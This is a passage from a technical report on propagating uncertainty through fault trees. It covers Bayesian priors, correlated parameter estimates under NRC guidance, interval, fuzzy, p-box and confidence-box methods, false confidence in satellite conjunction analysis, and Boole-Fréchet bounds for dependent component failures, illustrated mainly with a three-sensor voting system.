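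The discrepancy multiplies across redundant components. If two components must both fail and both have clean records, the Jeffreys prior lowers the mean by a factor of four. With three such components, the factor is eight. For the voter with its 0, 1 and 2 misses, the mean falls from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.7 × 10⁻⁶, and the test results give no reason to prefer either figure.

With more failures, the choice of prior soon makes little difference. The NRC training lecture *Uncertainty and Uncertainties* gives industry-wide failure counts for equipment in US nuclear plants. Explosive valves failed 3 times in 713 trials, and the uniform prior gives a mean 14% higher than the Jeffreys prior. Emergency diesel generators failed 214 times in 75,452 trials, and the two means differ by about 0.2%.

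Nuclear analysts often take the prior from industry experience instead. NRC training slides use a beta prior with parameters 0.957 and 190 for a failure to start, roughly equivalent to one failure in 191 tests. After 100 tests without a failure at a particular plant, this prior gives a mean of 0.0033, compared with 0.0098 from the uniform prior. The industry prior improves the estimate only if the plant's component resembles those in the industry data. According to the NRC lecture, pooled data increase confidence in the estimate for the population but not necessarily for the plant under study.

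The lognormal distribution, under which the logarithm of the failure probability follows a bell curve, is also common in nuclear practice. Analysts describe it by its median and an error factor, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median. Suppose an expert puts the 5th percentile of a valve's failure probability at 10⁻⁴ and the 95th at 10⁻². The median is then 10⁻³ and the error factor 10. The standard deviation σ of the natural logarithm follows from

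σ = ln(error factor)/1.645,

which is 1.40 here. The mean is the median times e^(σ²/2), or 0.0027, so the long upper tail pulls it well above the median.

### Moments instead of draws

When computing power was limited, analysts looked for ways to avoid Monte Carlo sampling. Apostolakis and Lee (1977), in *Methods for the Estimation of Confidence Bounds*, calculated the mean and variance of the top-event probability directly from those of the inputs and derived upper limits from these two numbers.

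For example, the voter's formula contains each sensor's probability only to the first power, so the formula's square contains no power above the second. If the three sensors' probabilities have independent distributions, their means and variances therefore determine the voter's mean and variance exactly. The voter's standard deviation is about 9.7 × 10⁻⁶, almost as large as its mean.

Apostolakis and Lee tried two ways of estimating a percentile from the moments. The first uses general inequalities such as Cantelli's, under which no distribution has more than 5% of its probability above the mean plus 4.36 standard deviations. For the voter this limit is 5.3 × 10⁻⁵. The limit is loose because it holds for every distribution. The second fits a curve from the flexible Johnson family, and in their examples it agreed well with Monte Carlo simulation. The lognormal belongs to this family, and a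 lognormal with the voter's mean and variance has its 95th percentile at 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, close to the simulated value.

The moment method has no sampling noise and shows which components contribute most to the variance. But the fitted curve is only a guess about the tail, and for a large tree with repeated events, the method takes more algebra than simulation does.

### How many draws are enough?

An analyst can estimate the noise in a simulated 95th percentile from the sorted draws. Each draw has a 0.95 probability of falling below the true percentile, so among 10,000 draws, the number below it will be within about 43 of 9,500 with 95% probability. The 9,457th and 9,543rd values therefore form an approximate 95% confidence interval for the percentile. For the voter, these values differ by roughly 6%, which is ample precision when the choice of prior can change the result by a factor of two.

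Wider distributions need more draws. *Sampling Size Issue in PRA Uncertainty Analysis* (Deng, 2018) calculates that a lognormal with error factor 10 takes 170,000 draws to estimate the mean with a relative deviation of 2% at 90% confidence. The arithmetic matches if the 2% is the full width of the confidence interval, or plus or minus 1%. By the same standard, the 95th percentile takes about 240,000 draws. Estimating that percentile to within plus or minus 10% takes about 2,400.

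The number of samples needed also depends on the structure of the tree. Deng finds that redundancy raises it greatly, because a product of several uncertain probabilities has a longer tail than any one of them. Deng also finds that the dominant cut sets largely determine the number. The NRC recommends Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input distribution into intervals of equal probability and draws once from each, so that the samples cover the whole distribution.

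### When two components share one unknown probability

The draws so far have been separate for each component, which is wrong if the estimates come from the same data. For example, a plant may have two valves of the same make whose failure probability is known only from the pooled record of all such valves. The unknown probability is the same for both valves, so if it is higher than expected for one, it is equally high for the other.

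Suppose the shared probability p is either 0 or 0.02, with equal chances, and the system fails if both valves fail. In half of all cases the product is 0.02² = 0.0004, and otherwise it is zero, so its mean is 0.0002. Separate draws would put both valves at 0.02 in only a quarter of cases and give a mean of 0.0001. In general,

E[p²] = E[p]² + Var(p),

where E denotes the mean. Separate draws give only the first term, so they understate the mean by exactly the variance. Nuclear analysts call the effect the state-of-knowledge correlation.

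This is data dependence rather than event dependence, because the two valves can still fail independently of each other given the value of p. A later section covers event dependence, in which components tend to fail on the same demands. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022) treats the two as separate levels of dependence and finds that the distinction can change a result dramatically.

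If the component failure probability has a lognormal distribution, the true mean probability that k components all fail is e^(σ²k(k−1)/2) times the mean obtained by drawing a separate value for each component. This factor depends only on the error factor and k, not on how reliable the components are.

| Error factor | Understatement, two components | Understatement, three components |
|---|---|---|
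| 3 | 1.6-fold | 3.8-fold |
| 5 | 2.6-fold | 18-fold |
| 10 | 7.1-fold | 360-fold |
| 30 | 72-fold | 370,000-fold |

Beta posteriors from clean records have much shorter tails. With a uniform prior, the understatement is 2-fold for two components and 6-fold for three. If two identical cameras share a record of no misses in 1,000 encounters, the mean probability that both miss is 2.0 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ if they are sampled independently, and the 95th percentile is 8.9 × 10⁻⁶ rather than 4.0 × 10⁻⁶. The 95th percentile for the shared record can be calculated without simulation. When a coherent tree has a single unknown, all the components reach their 95th percentiles together, so setting each one to that value gives the system's 95th percentile exactly. For separately tested sensors, the same calculation is too pessimistic.

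The larger factors in the table are somewhat suspect. With an error factor of 10 and three components, half of the mean comes from values of p more than 4.2 standard deviations above the median on the logarithmic scale. Only about one draw in 75,000 lands there, so a run of 10,000 will usually miss the region and give too low a mean, even if the analyst has set up the correlation correctly. It is also unknown whether the lognormal is right that far out, because an expert who supplied the 5th and 95th percentiles gave no information about that region. The 360-fold factor follows correctly from the lognormal assumption, but it is weak evidence about real valves.

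Sharing one sampled failure probability among the components under an OR gate does not change the mean of the sum of their probabilities, because the mean of a sum does not depend on whether its terms are correlated. It does increase the variance, which for ten components is ten times what separate draws would give.

### What US nuclear guidance requires

In a regulatory guide, the NRC endorses, with some exceptions, a standard for probabilistic risk assessment from two American engineering societies. The standard sets three levels of rigour. At the lowest level, a point estimate of the risk is enough unless the state-of-knowledge correlation is important. The middle level requires a mean that accounts for the correlation where it is significant. The highest level requires the analyst to propagate the distributions of all inputs, including the correlation, by Monte Carlo or a comparable method.

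In the 2017 revision of its guidance on uncertainty, the NRC explains how to do this. The analyst groups all basic events whose probabilities come from the same data. In each pass, the program draws one value per group and uses it for every event in that group. These groups differ from groups of components exposed to a common-cause failure, and accounting for one does not account for the other. For example, all pumps of one type in a plant may share a failure estimate, but only those in the same system share a common cause.

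The guidance also includes a worked example with two valves, taken from a 1981 paper by Apostolakis and Kaplan. Each valve has a mean failure probability of 0.0015, and ignoring the correlation understates the mean for the pair 2.7-fold and the variance about 50-fold. A less obvious error can occur before the simulation begins, when programs discard cut sets below some threshold, such as 10⁻⁹ per year, to keep large models manageable. They usually apply this threshold to point estimates. A cut set of three valves with a shared error factor of 10 might have a point estimate of 10⁻¹⁰ and a true mean of 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, so the program would delete it even though its mean is above the threshold.

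The correlation matters more for a whole plant when more of the important cut sets contain groups of correlated components. EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, published *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008) as a companion to the NRC guidance. It reports that the correlation raised the estimated frequency of core damage by less than 10% in several models. By its thresholds, the increase from pairs of correlated components stays below 10% if the affected cut sets contribute no more than about 18% of the total risk at an error factor of 3, or about 2% at an error factor of 10. EPRI adds that explicit common-cause events usually contribute more than the correction for this correlation, but that the correction can be large for particular accidents, such as two valves rupturing together.

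The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, on changes to a plant's licence, therefore allows a licensee to skip the formal propagation after showing that the correlation is unimportant to the decision. This may be, for instance, because most of the contributing cut sets do not contain several events that rely on the same parameter.

### What the percentile means, and why regulators use the mean

In an example of such a result from Martz (1993), *Is Probability of Frequency Too Narrow?*, risk analysts say they are 95% confident that the annual probability of ten or more early deaths from accidents at a plant is at most 10⁻⁷. The annual probability is a frequency, but the 95% is a degree of belief and doesn't guarantee how often such statements are right. For the voter, the full statement is that there is a 95% probability that its failure probability is below 3.0 × 10⁻⁵, given uniform priors, sensors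 that miss independently, and a vote that fails when two sensors miss.

If one of these assumptions is wrong, taking more draws only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong percentile. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) warns that readers may mistake the apparent precision of such estimates for accuracy when the uncertainty comes mainly from incomplete knowledge.

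The mean and the 95th percentile have different uses. The mean is the probability that the system fails on the next demand, given all the analyst's inputs. Multiplied by the number of demands, it gives the expected number of failures, which is needed for comparing costs and benefits. The 95th percentile indicates how high the failure probability might plausibly be. Suppose two systems have a mean failure probability of 10⁻⁵, but one probability is known precisely and the other is lognormally distributed with an error factor of 10. Over the same number of demands, both systems have the same expected number of failures, but the second has a 95th percentile of 3.8 × 10⁻⁵. An authority that wants to be fairly sure that each approved design meets a limit would treat them differently.

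US nuclear regulators compare the mean with their guidelines. In its 2009 guidance, the NRC considered requiring a high percentile to meet the limit instead, and noted that 95% was the traditional level of assurance. It saw two main drawbacks. The safety goals were written for means, so a percentile rule would require new goals. Analysts also choose a distribution's shape with its central 90% in mind and pay little attention to the tails, so a high percentile can be overly conservative or give false assurance. The NRC acknowledged that the mean is also sensitive to the tails and that no option is clearly better in theory. Means also have a practical advantage, because an analyst can add the means for fires, floods and equipment failures to get the mean for the plant, which does not work for percentiles.

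The NRC is somewhat reassured that the mean typically falls between the 70th and 80th percentiles in nuclear risk assessments. A plant whose mean exactly meets a guideline would therefore have a 20 to 30% probability of exceeding it. For the voter, whose distribution is less skewed, that probability is more than a third.

The 95th percentile is not always the more cautious number, though. If the mean of a lognormal stays fixed while its error factor grows, the 95th percentile rises to a maximum of 3.9 times the mean at an error factor of 15, then falls. It drops below the mean once the error factor exceeds about 220. For the same mean, someone who knows almost nothing about a component could therefore report a lower 95th percentile than someone who has tested it.

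## Can uncertainty be propagated without choosing a prior?

Monte Carlo propagation requires a probability distribution for every component, and when components have rarely failed, the choice of prior can change the result by a factor of two or more. Several other methods require less information. Intervals need only a lower and an upper limit for each failure probability. Fuzzy numbers and p-boxes add some information about the values between those limits, and confidence boxes convert test counts into confidence limits at every confidence level. The methods also differ in what an analyst can conclude from the result.

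### Intervals

An analyst who uses intervals states limits for each failure probability and makes no claim about which values between them are more likely. In a coherent tree, one evaluation with all the lower limits and one with all the upper limits give the exact range of the top-event probability. The range has no confidence level unless the analyst can say how often all the input limits hold at the same time.

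Software that applies interval arithmetic one operation at a time can produce a range that is too wide, because it treats each appearance of a variable as a separate unknown. If x lies between 1 and 2, it calculates a range of −1 to 1 for x − x, which is always zero. The voter's formula, p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃, has the same problem. If each sensor's miss probability lies between 0.1 and 0.2, the exact range for the voter is 0.028 to 0.104. Term-by-term arithmetic gives 0.014 to 0.118, because it uses different values of the same probabilities in the added and subtracted terms.

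In *An Imprecise Fault Tree Approach to Quantifying Reliability Bounds*, Belkacem, Lounis and colleagues try to reduce this excess width with affine arithmetic, which labels each source of uncertainty and tracks it through the calculation. In a tree for a boiler's water supply, where corrosion damages the components, this narrowed the system's interval by 22.7%. In a second tree, for the release of flammable vapour, the interval shrank from 0.0070–0.154 to 0.0086–0.114. However, their version discards products of two uncertainties, so the narrower interval may leave out possible values.

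A simpler remedy for these trees is to evaluate each one twice, once with the worst rates and once with the best, which would give the exact range. This works because, in the formula that Belkacem and colleagues use for a repairable component, a higher failure rate always makes it more likely that the component is out of service, and faster repair always makes it less likely. All their gates are monotone too.

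### Fuzzy numbers

A fuzzy number gives every possible value a membership degree between 0 and 1, which Dang and colleagues interpret as trust in that value. In their road trip example, the phone's failure probability is 0.8 with degree 1 or 0.5 with degree 0.7, while the engine and battery have fixed values. The trip's failure probability is then 0.368 with degree 1 or 0.23 with degree 0.7. When several inputs are fuzzy, each combination of their values receives the lowest degree among those values, and an output produced by several combinations receives the highest of their degrees.

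A fuzzy number can be thought of as a stack of intervals, one for each degree of membership. A common shape is a triangle, such as one that peaks at 0.0010 and falls to zero at 0.0008 and 0.0012. The values with a degree of at least 0.5 then run from 0.0009 to 0.0011, and higher degrees give narrower intervals. Multiplying two triangular fuzzy numbers does not produce another triangle, which makes exact arithmetic awkward, and many analysts force the result back into a triangle. This generally overstates the top-event probability by an amount that nobody can bound in advance.

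In 2025 Dang and colleagues proved that any exact algorithm for ordinary fault trees also works for fuzzy ones. The analyst chooses a number of membership levels and runs the algorithm twice at each, once with the lower ends of all the intervals and once with the upper ends, so ten levels take twenty runs. The proof relies on the monotonicity of coherent trees and requires the values at or above each level to form a closed interval, as they do for the usual shapes of fuzzy number. The method handles repeated events correctly if the underlying algorithm does.

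The extra computation is small in practice. Dang and colleagues ran an existing program on 125 randomly generated trees with an average of 239 nodes, using ten levels and inputs that varied by up to 20% either way. Each tree took less than three seconds. Plain intervals are the special case in which all values inside the limits have degree 1.

Unlike a confidence level, however, a membership degree does not describe how often a rule is right over repeated samples. Experts often supply it by translating phrases such as "very low" into numbers.

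Fuzzy arithmetic also gives a result the lowest degree among its inputs, regardless of how many there are, which differs from the rules for combining confidence. Suppose an engineer builds a fuzzy number for each of the three sensors by stacking its confidence limits, so that one level corresponds to the 95% bounds. The fuzzy calculation combines the three bounds into a voter failure probability of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ and assigns it to the same level, but inserting three separate 95% bounds into the tree guarantees only 85% confidence. Fuzzy numbers are suitable for carrying graded expert opinion through a tree, but they cannot preserve a statistical guarantee.

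### P-boxes and Dempster-Shafer structures

A p-box consists of two cumulative distribution curves and includes every distribution whose curve lies between them. For example, an analyst who cannot choose between the uniform and Jeffreys priors after 1,000 clean tests can use a p-box that encloses both posteriors, whose 95th percentiles are 0.0030 and 0.0019, respectively. A p-box reduces to an interval when the analyst knows only the end points, and to an ordinary distribution when the two curves coincide.

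Propagation through a coherent tree resembles ordinary Monte Carlo simulation. For each component, the computer draws a random height between 0 and 1 and finds the values at which the two curves reach that height, which form an interval. It then evaluates the tree once with all the lower ends and once with all the upper ends. After many passes, the sorted lower results form one edge of the system's p-box and the sorted upper results form the other. This takes about twice as much computation as a single simulation.

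The output bounds every percentile of the top-event probability, provided the component p-boxes contain the right distributions and it is appropriate to draw each component's probability separately. If an edge of a p-box comes from a prior, the percentile is still a degree of belief. The p-box only shows how much the result depends on the choice among the priors it covers.

Dempster-Shafer theory instead assigns probability mass to sets of possibilities, including the set that stands for "don't know". Aguirre, Sallak and Schön, in *Transferable Belief Model for incorporating failure dependencies in reliability analysis*, consider two redundant components. They assign the following masses:

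| Component | Failed | Working | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The belief in a system failure counts only the mass that clearly supports it, 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015. The plausibility also counts the undecided mass, which gives 0.35 × 0.15 = 0.0525. Multiplying the endpoints of the plain intervals 0.30–0.35 and 0.05–0.15 gives the same two numbers, so belief functions make no difference to the bounds for independent components in an AND gate.

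The methods give different results when Aguirre and colleagues add a possible shared cause that makes both components fail together or work together. The Dempster-Shafer range is then narrower than the range from interval probabilities. But some of the mass now falls on contradictions, such as one component failing and the other working while the shared cause is active. The combination rule discards this mass and scales up the rest. Aguirre and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have found that the rule gives wrong conclusions when sources conflict seriously, so a narrower range is not necessarily more accurate.

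A p-box can be converted to a Dempster-Shafer structure for the unknown failure probability by cutting it into horizontal slices. For example, 100 slices give 100 intervals, each with a mass of 0.01.

### The imprecise Dirichlet model

The imprecise Dirichlet model replaces a single prior with a whole class of them. For a component that either fails or works, the class contains every beta prior that carries the weight of s earlier tests, whatever its mean. After x failures in n tests, the posterior mean lies between

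x/(n + s) and (x + s)/(n + s).

With s = 1, a record of 1,000 clean tests gives a range from 0 to 0.0010.

Troffaes and Coolen, in *On the use of the imprecise Dirichlet model with fault trees*, apply the model to an AND gate with two inputs. If the components fail independently and have separate test records, the system's lower limit is the product of the components' lower limits, and likewise for the upper limit. Limits for larger coherent trees are just as easy to calculate under these conditions. The top-event probability is linear in each component probability, so its mean can be calculated from the component means, and setting all of those to their lower or upper limits gives the corresponding limit for the system.

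For the voter, s = 1 gives a range from 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The lower end comes from the observed shares of misses, and the upper end is the figure Werling and colleagues published. According to Ferson and colleagues, Walley, who developed the model, recommended s = 1 or s = 2 and preferred 2. Setting s = 2 raises the upper end to 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. The analyst no longer has to choose the prior's mean but still has to choose its weight, and that choice can more than double the upper end.

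The model becomes harder to use when the data come from different levels of the system. If engineers have tested only the complete two-component system, the upper probability that component A fails stays at 1, because they cannot tell from a working system which component kept it working. Troffaes and Coolen also drop the assumption of independence and allow for selective testing or reporting. If each component fails in 1% of its tests, the system's failure probability can then lie anywhere between 0 and about 1%, no matter how many tests the engineers run. Troffaes and Coolen call extending such calculations to the trees that engineers use in practice "a huge problem".

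The model outputs a range of mean failure probabilities, one for each prior in the class. This range does not indicate how often a bound would be right in repeated samples. With s = 1, however, the outermost posterior distributions coincide with the edges of a structure that has a confidence interpretation.

### Confidence boxes

A confidence box, or c-box, is a p-box for an unknown parameter from which an analyst can read confidence intervals at every level. After x failures in n tests, the c-box for a component's failure probability lies between the distributions

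Beta(x, n − x + 1) and Beta(x + 1, n − x).

The 95% upper limit is the value at which the right-hand curve reaches 0.95, and it equals the Clopper-Pearson bound. The 95% lower limit is the value at which the left-hand curve reaches 0.05. For two failures in ten tests, the lower limit is 0.037 and the upper limit is 0.507, and together they form a 90% interval.

The c-box needs two edges because failure counts are whole numbers, so no single curve can give exact limits at every confidence level. If a component has never failed, the left edge is at zero, since the data do not rule out a perfect component. If nobody has tested the component, the c-box spans 0 to 1.

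The c-box also shows when a Bayesian percentile can serve as a confidence bound for a single component. The uniform prior gives the posterior Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1), which differs from the right-hand edge of the box by only one test. With 1,000 tests, its 95th percentile is practically equal to the Clopper-Pearson bound. The Jeffreys posterior lies further inside the box, and its 95th percentile after 1,000 tests without a failure is 0.0019. But a component whose true failure probability is just above 0.0019 passes all 1,000 tests in almost 15% of samples, so this percentile would be too low that often, while a 95% confidence bound should be too low in at most 5% of samples.

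Analysts propagate c-boxes with the same simulation they use for p-boxes. In a coherent tree, draws from the right-hand edges give the upper limits and draws from the left-hand edges give the lower ones. The voter's 95% upper limit is about 3.0 × 10⁻⁵, nearly equal to the percentile from the uniform prior. Its 95% lower limit is about 5.5 × 10⁻⁸.

These numbers are valid confidence limits if passing independent c-boxes through a function yields another valid c-box, which Ferson and colleagues say Balch (2012) proved in *Mathematical foundations for a theory of confidence structures*. If the result holds, the analyst gets limits at every confidence level from one simulation and does not have to divide δ among the components. Ferson and colleagues also note that the statistician David Cox had advised against treating confidence distributions as probability distributions in calculations.

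Independence here refers to the test data. If three sensors encounter the same 1,000 pedestrians, heavy fog on one day could increase all three counts. The theorem would then not apply, but the Bonferroni bound would still be valid. If two identical cameras share one unknown failure probability and one test record, they have a single c-box, and each pass must use the same draw for both.

Ferson and colleagues illustrate the gain with the difference between the means of two normal populations, estimated from four measurements of each. Subtracting separate confidence intervals for the two means, with their confidence levels raised to give 95% overall, gives an interval of 0.37 to 6.67. Propagating the c-boxes gives 1.10 to 5.94, which is 23% narrower. They also provide code to check by simulation how often such intervals contain the true value. But a difference is a linear function, and the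 known problems with propagating confidence arise when the function is curved.

### False confidence

Satellite operators encounter one of these problems when they combine the uncertain positions of two objects into a probability of collision. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) shows that poor tracking data can make this probability misleadingly low. If the uncertainty in the relative position is ten times the combined size of the objects, the calculation always gives at least 99.5% confidence that they will miss, even if they are on a collision course. The simulated positions spread over such a large area that few can fall within the small region that means a collision.

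A low alarm threshold only partly solves the problem. A NASA team treats a collision probability above 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculate that this threshold detects 91% of head-on collisions when the uncertainty is ten times the combined size, but only 65% when it is twenty times. For two objects with a combined radius of five metres, the threshold can never detect a collision while the uncertainty exceeds about 170 metres.

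Their false confidence theorem states that every method that expresses statistical uncertainty as an ordinary continuous probability distribution has this defect for some statements. For any level of belief and any frequency below 100%, there is a false statement that receives at least that much belief at least that often. The proof uses a region around the true value so small that the distribution assigns it almost no probability. The statement "the true value lies outside this region" is false but receives nearly all the probability.

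The theorem applies to confidence distributions as well as Bayesian posteriors. By itself it causes few problems for fault tree analysis, because nobody needs to know whether a failure probability lies outside a tiny region around, say, 0.0021. Balch and colleagues accept that analysts must check in each application whether the affected statements matter. For an engineer, the relevant statement is that the top-event probability lies below some limit.

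Roughly, Martin (2024) proves in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* that false confidence affects statements of the form "the true value lies outside this convex set". A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The collision region is a disc, which is convex, so "the satellites will miss" is such a statement.

One of Martin's examples also shows that the theorem on c-boxes, as Ferson and colleagues summarize it, is too broad. In the example, the two coordinates of a point have independent measurement errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the point's true distance from the origin is 1. Each coordinate has an exact confidence distribution, but the combined distribution for the distance always puts more than 60% of its probability above 1. A 60% lower limit from this distribution is therefore above the true distance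 in every sample.

Lee and Lee (2023), in *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution*, agree that combining the coordinates this way loses the guarantee, but disagree about the remedy. Martin favours belief functions built from nested sets, which rarely give strong support to any given false statement. Lee and Lee object that in the satellite problem such functions are worse for deciding whether to act. They instead defend a confidence distribution that Cunen and colleagues derived in 2020 directly from the measured distance. Its intervals keep their stated coverage. Buehler's construction likewise derives the system's limit from all the test results together, without first assigning distributions to the components.

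### Upper and lower limits in a fault tree

For upper limits on a fault tree, the direction of the error is more favourable. Let θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ be the natural logarithms of the sensors' miss probabilities. The product p₁p₂ then becomes e^(θ₁ + θ₂), and the voter's rare-event sum is

e^(θ₁ + θ₂) + e^(θ₁ + θ₃) + e^(θ₂ + θ₃).

Each term is a convex function, meaning that its graph curves upwards, so the sum is also convex. The same is true of the rare-event sum for any coherent tree. If P is the true top-event probability, the combinations of θ values that give P or less therefore form a convex set, with the true combination on its boundary. By Martin's result, the false but pessimistic statement "the top-event probability is higher than P" receives too much confidence.

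The effect on the limits follows from Martin's proof. Consider the case where the estimated logarithms have normal errors of known size and the analyst simulates from normal distributions centred on the estimates. A plane can be drawn that touches the convex set at the true combination, with the whole set on one side. Over repeated samples, the share of simulated draws beyond this plane is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, because a flat boundary reduces the problem to a single normal variable. The share of draws with a top-event probability above P is larger, since it includes everything beyond the plane and some draws on the near side.

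- The 95% upper limit is too low only if fewer than 5% of the draws exceed P. This happens in less than 5% of samples, so the upper limit errs on the safe side.
- The 95% lower limit is too high if more than 95% of the draws exceed P. This happens in more than 5% of samples, so the lower limit does not have its stated confidence.

A single AND gate is an exception. Its formula has only one exponential term, so the boundary is flat and both limits are exact in this approximation.

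With many components, the error in the lower limit can be large. Suppose a system needs all of its 100 equally reliable components, and the logarithm of each component's estimated failure probability has a standard error of 0.32, roughly what ten observed failures would give. In the normal model, the 95% lower limit is then too high in almost nine out of ten samples.

C-boxes for failure counts can avoid this error because they have two edges. When failures are rare and every component is tested the same number of times, the left-hand edges in a series system add up to the left-hand edge for the total number of failures. The lower limit is then the ordinary Clopper-Pearson limit for that total, which is valid.

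The derivation uses a normal approximation that needs several failures per component, and the logarithm is undefined for a component with no observed failures. The result also depends on using the logarithmic scale. If the approximation were made for the probabilities themselves, the convex set for an AND gate would contain the pairs whose product is P or more, and the same argument would give a reason to doubt that the upper limit is safe. The logarithmic version gives a reason to expect safe upper limits, but it does not prove that they are safe for small failure counts.

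### Two components, three limits

An exact comparison is possible when no failures have been observed. Suppose two components fail independently, and each has passed all 1,000 of its own tests. The table gives three 95% upper limits for a system that fails only if both components fail (AND) and for one that fails if either does (OR).

| Method | AND gate | OR gate |
|---|---|---|
| Buehler's construction | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ |
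| C-box simulation | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.7 × 10⁻³ |
| Bonferroni | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻³ |

Buehler's construction keeps every pair of failure probabilities for which two clean records have a probability above 0.05:

(1 − p₁)¹⁰⁰⁰ × (1 − p₂)¹⁰⁰⁰ > 0.05.

For small probabilities, this means p₁ + p₂ is below about 0.0030, which is also the limit for the OR gate. The product p₁p₂ is largest when both probabilities are 0.0015, which gives the limit for the AND gate.

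In the simulation, the right-hand edge for each component is Beta(1, 1000), which is close to an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.001. The sum of two such draws exceeds t with probability (1 + 1000t)e^(−1000t), which equals 0.05 when t is 0.0047. The 95th percentile of their product is 4.0 × 10⁻⁶. The Bonferroni method gives each component an error probability of 0.025 and so a bound of 0.0037. Squaring this bound gives the limit for the AND gate, and doubling it gives the limit for the OR gate.

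The simulated limits are safe here but higher than necessary. If both true failure probabilities are just above 0.0020, the system's true probability in the AND case is just above 4.0 × 10⁻⁶. A single test failure raises the simulated limit to about 7.2 × 10⁻⁶, so the limit is too low only if both components pass all their tests. That happens in 1.8% of samples, well below the permitted 5%.

For an OR gate with equally tested components and rare failures, the simulated upper limit is always valid. The exact limit depends on the total number of failures and in effect adds one to it. The c-boxes add one failure for each component, so their limit can only be higher. With two components it is about 60% higher, and the gap grows as the system gets larger.

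For the earlier system, which needs all of its 100 components and has 1,000 failure-free tests of each, the c-box simulation gives a 95% upper limit of 0.11, as if the tests had produced 100 failures. The exact limit is 0.0030 and the Bonferroni limit is 0.53. A simulation with uniform priors gives practically the same result as the c-boxes, so an apparently neutral prior can raise the upper limit for a long series of well-tested components to 37 times the exact value.

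The analyst can avoid much of this excess by grouping components before the simulation. Using Li's formula for clean records, the analyst can treat a whole series as one component in the tree, with as many clean tests as its least-tested member. In this example, that is 1,000 clean tests, which gives an upper limit of 0.0030. The simulation then has to combine only the groups, provided that no component appears in more than one.

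## What if components fail together?

Except for a bound by Bishop and Povyakalo, every figure so far for the three-sensor voter assumes that the sensors miss pedestrians independently. Without this assumption, the voter could fail up to about 270 times as often with the same miss probabilities. Several models give figures between these extremes, but each requires information beyond the sensors' separate test counts.

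### Event dependence and data dependence

Components have event dependence when they tend to fail on the same demands, and data dependence when their estimates come from the same data. Event dependence can occur with or without data dependence. Ferson and Sentz (2017) point out in *Dependence among probability boxes in fault trees* that each combination of assumptions about the two gives a different answer.

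Two redundant cameras with clean records of 1,000 encounters show how different. With uniform priors, the mean probability that both miss the same pedestrian is:

| | Separate test records | One shared record |
|---|---|---|
| Misses independent | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Misses overlap as much as possible | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |

In the bottom row, the better camera never misses a pedestrian whom the other detects, so the joint probability is the smaller of the two miss probabilities. Sharing a record, which causes the state-of-knowledge correlation, doubles the result in both rows. Overlapping misses multiply the result by 500. Drawing one value for both cameras in a Monte Carlo simulation corrects for the shared record but not for the overlapping misses.

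### Bounds that assume nothing about dependence

The probabilities a and b of two events limit the probability of their combination, however the events are related:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b)

max(a, b) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, a + b).

These are the Boole-Fréchet bounds. Two events cannot occur together more often than either one occurs, which gives the upper limit for AND and the lower limit for OR. The other two limits follow from the identity P(A or B) = a + b − P(A and B). Because P(A or B) is at most 1, P(A and B) is at least a + b − 1. P(A and B) is also never negative, so P(A or B) is at most a + b. These limits cannot be narrowed without further information, because each is reached under some form of dependence.

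*Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) applies the bounds to a textbook fault tree for a pressure tank. The tank ruptures if it is defective, if a relay fails, or if a pressure switch fails together with at least one of three other parts. If failures are assumed independent, the probability of rupture is 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ per demand. With no assumption about dependence, it lies between 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. Nearly all the increase comes from the tree's only AND gate, which contributes 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ under independence and up to 10⁻⁴ without that assumption.

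For the voter, the posterior means of the miss probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. A failed vote requires at least two misses, and sensor 3 can supply only one of them. Sensor 1 or sensor 2 must therefore have missed the pedestrian too, so

P(voter fails) ≤ p₁ + p₂ = 3/1002 ≈ 0.0030.

The voter reaches this limit if the sensors miss pedestrians in the following pattern:

| Sensors that miss | Probability |
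|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1/1002 |
| 2 and 3 | 2/1002 |
| None | 999/1002 |

Each sensor has the right miss probability, and every miss coincides with exactly one other. The voter then fails as often as sensor 3 misses, and more often than either of the other sensors misses. This is worse than when the misses overlap as much as possible. If sensor 1 misses only when sensor 2 does, and sensor 2 only when sensor 3 does, the voter fails with probability 2/1002, because some of sensor 3's misses occur alone and don't make the voter fail.

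Partial knowledge of the dependence may not help much. Even if engineers could prove that sensors 1 and 2 miss independently, the limit would fall by less than 0.1%, because sensor 3 might still miss whenever either of them does. Engineers can often argue that similar components are never negatively dependent, meaning that they fail together at least as often as independent ones would. For an AND gate, that raises the lower limit from zero to ab but doesn't change the upper limit, which is the one that matters for safety.

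Applying the two-event bounds gate by gate to the voter's three cut sets gives 4/1002. This bound is valid but too high, because each sensor appears in two cut sets. Linear programming finds the exact limit. The unknowns are the probabilities of the eight combinations of sensor states, which must add up to 1 and match the sensors' three miss probabilities. The program maximises the total probability of the four combinations with at least two misses. Ferson and colleagues warn that the best possible bounds are NP-hard to compute in general, although looser valid bounds take little computation.

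The same reasoning works with confidence bounds. The Bonferroni bounds for the three sensors were 4.1, 6.0 and 7.7 misses per thousand. Since each failed vote involves at least two misses, the voter's failure probability is at most half their sum, 0.0089. This bound has 95% confidence even if the misses or the test counts are dependent, but it is almost ninety times the bound of 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ that holds when the misses are independent.

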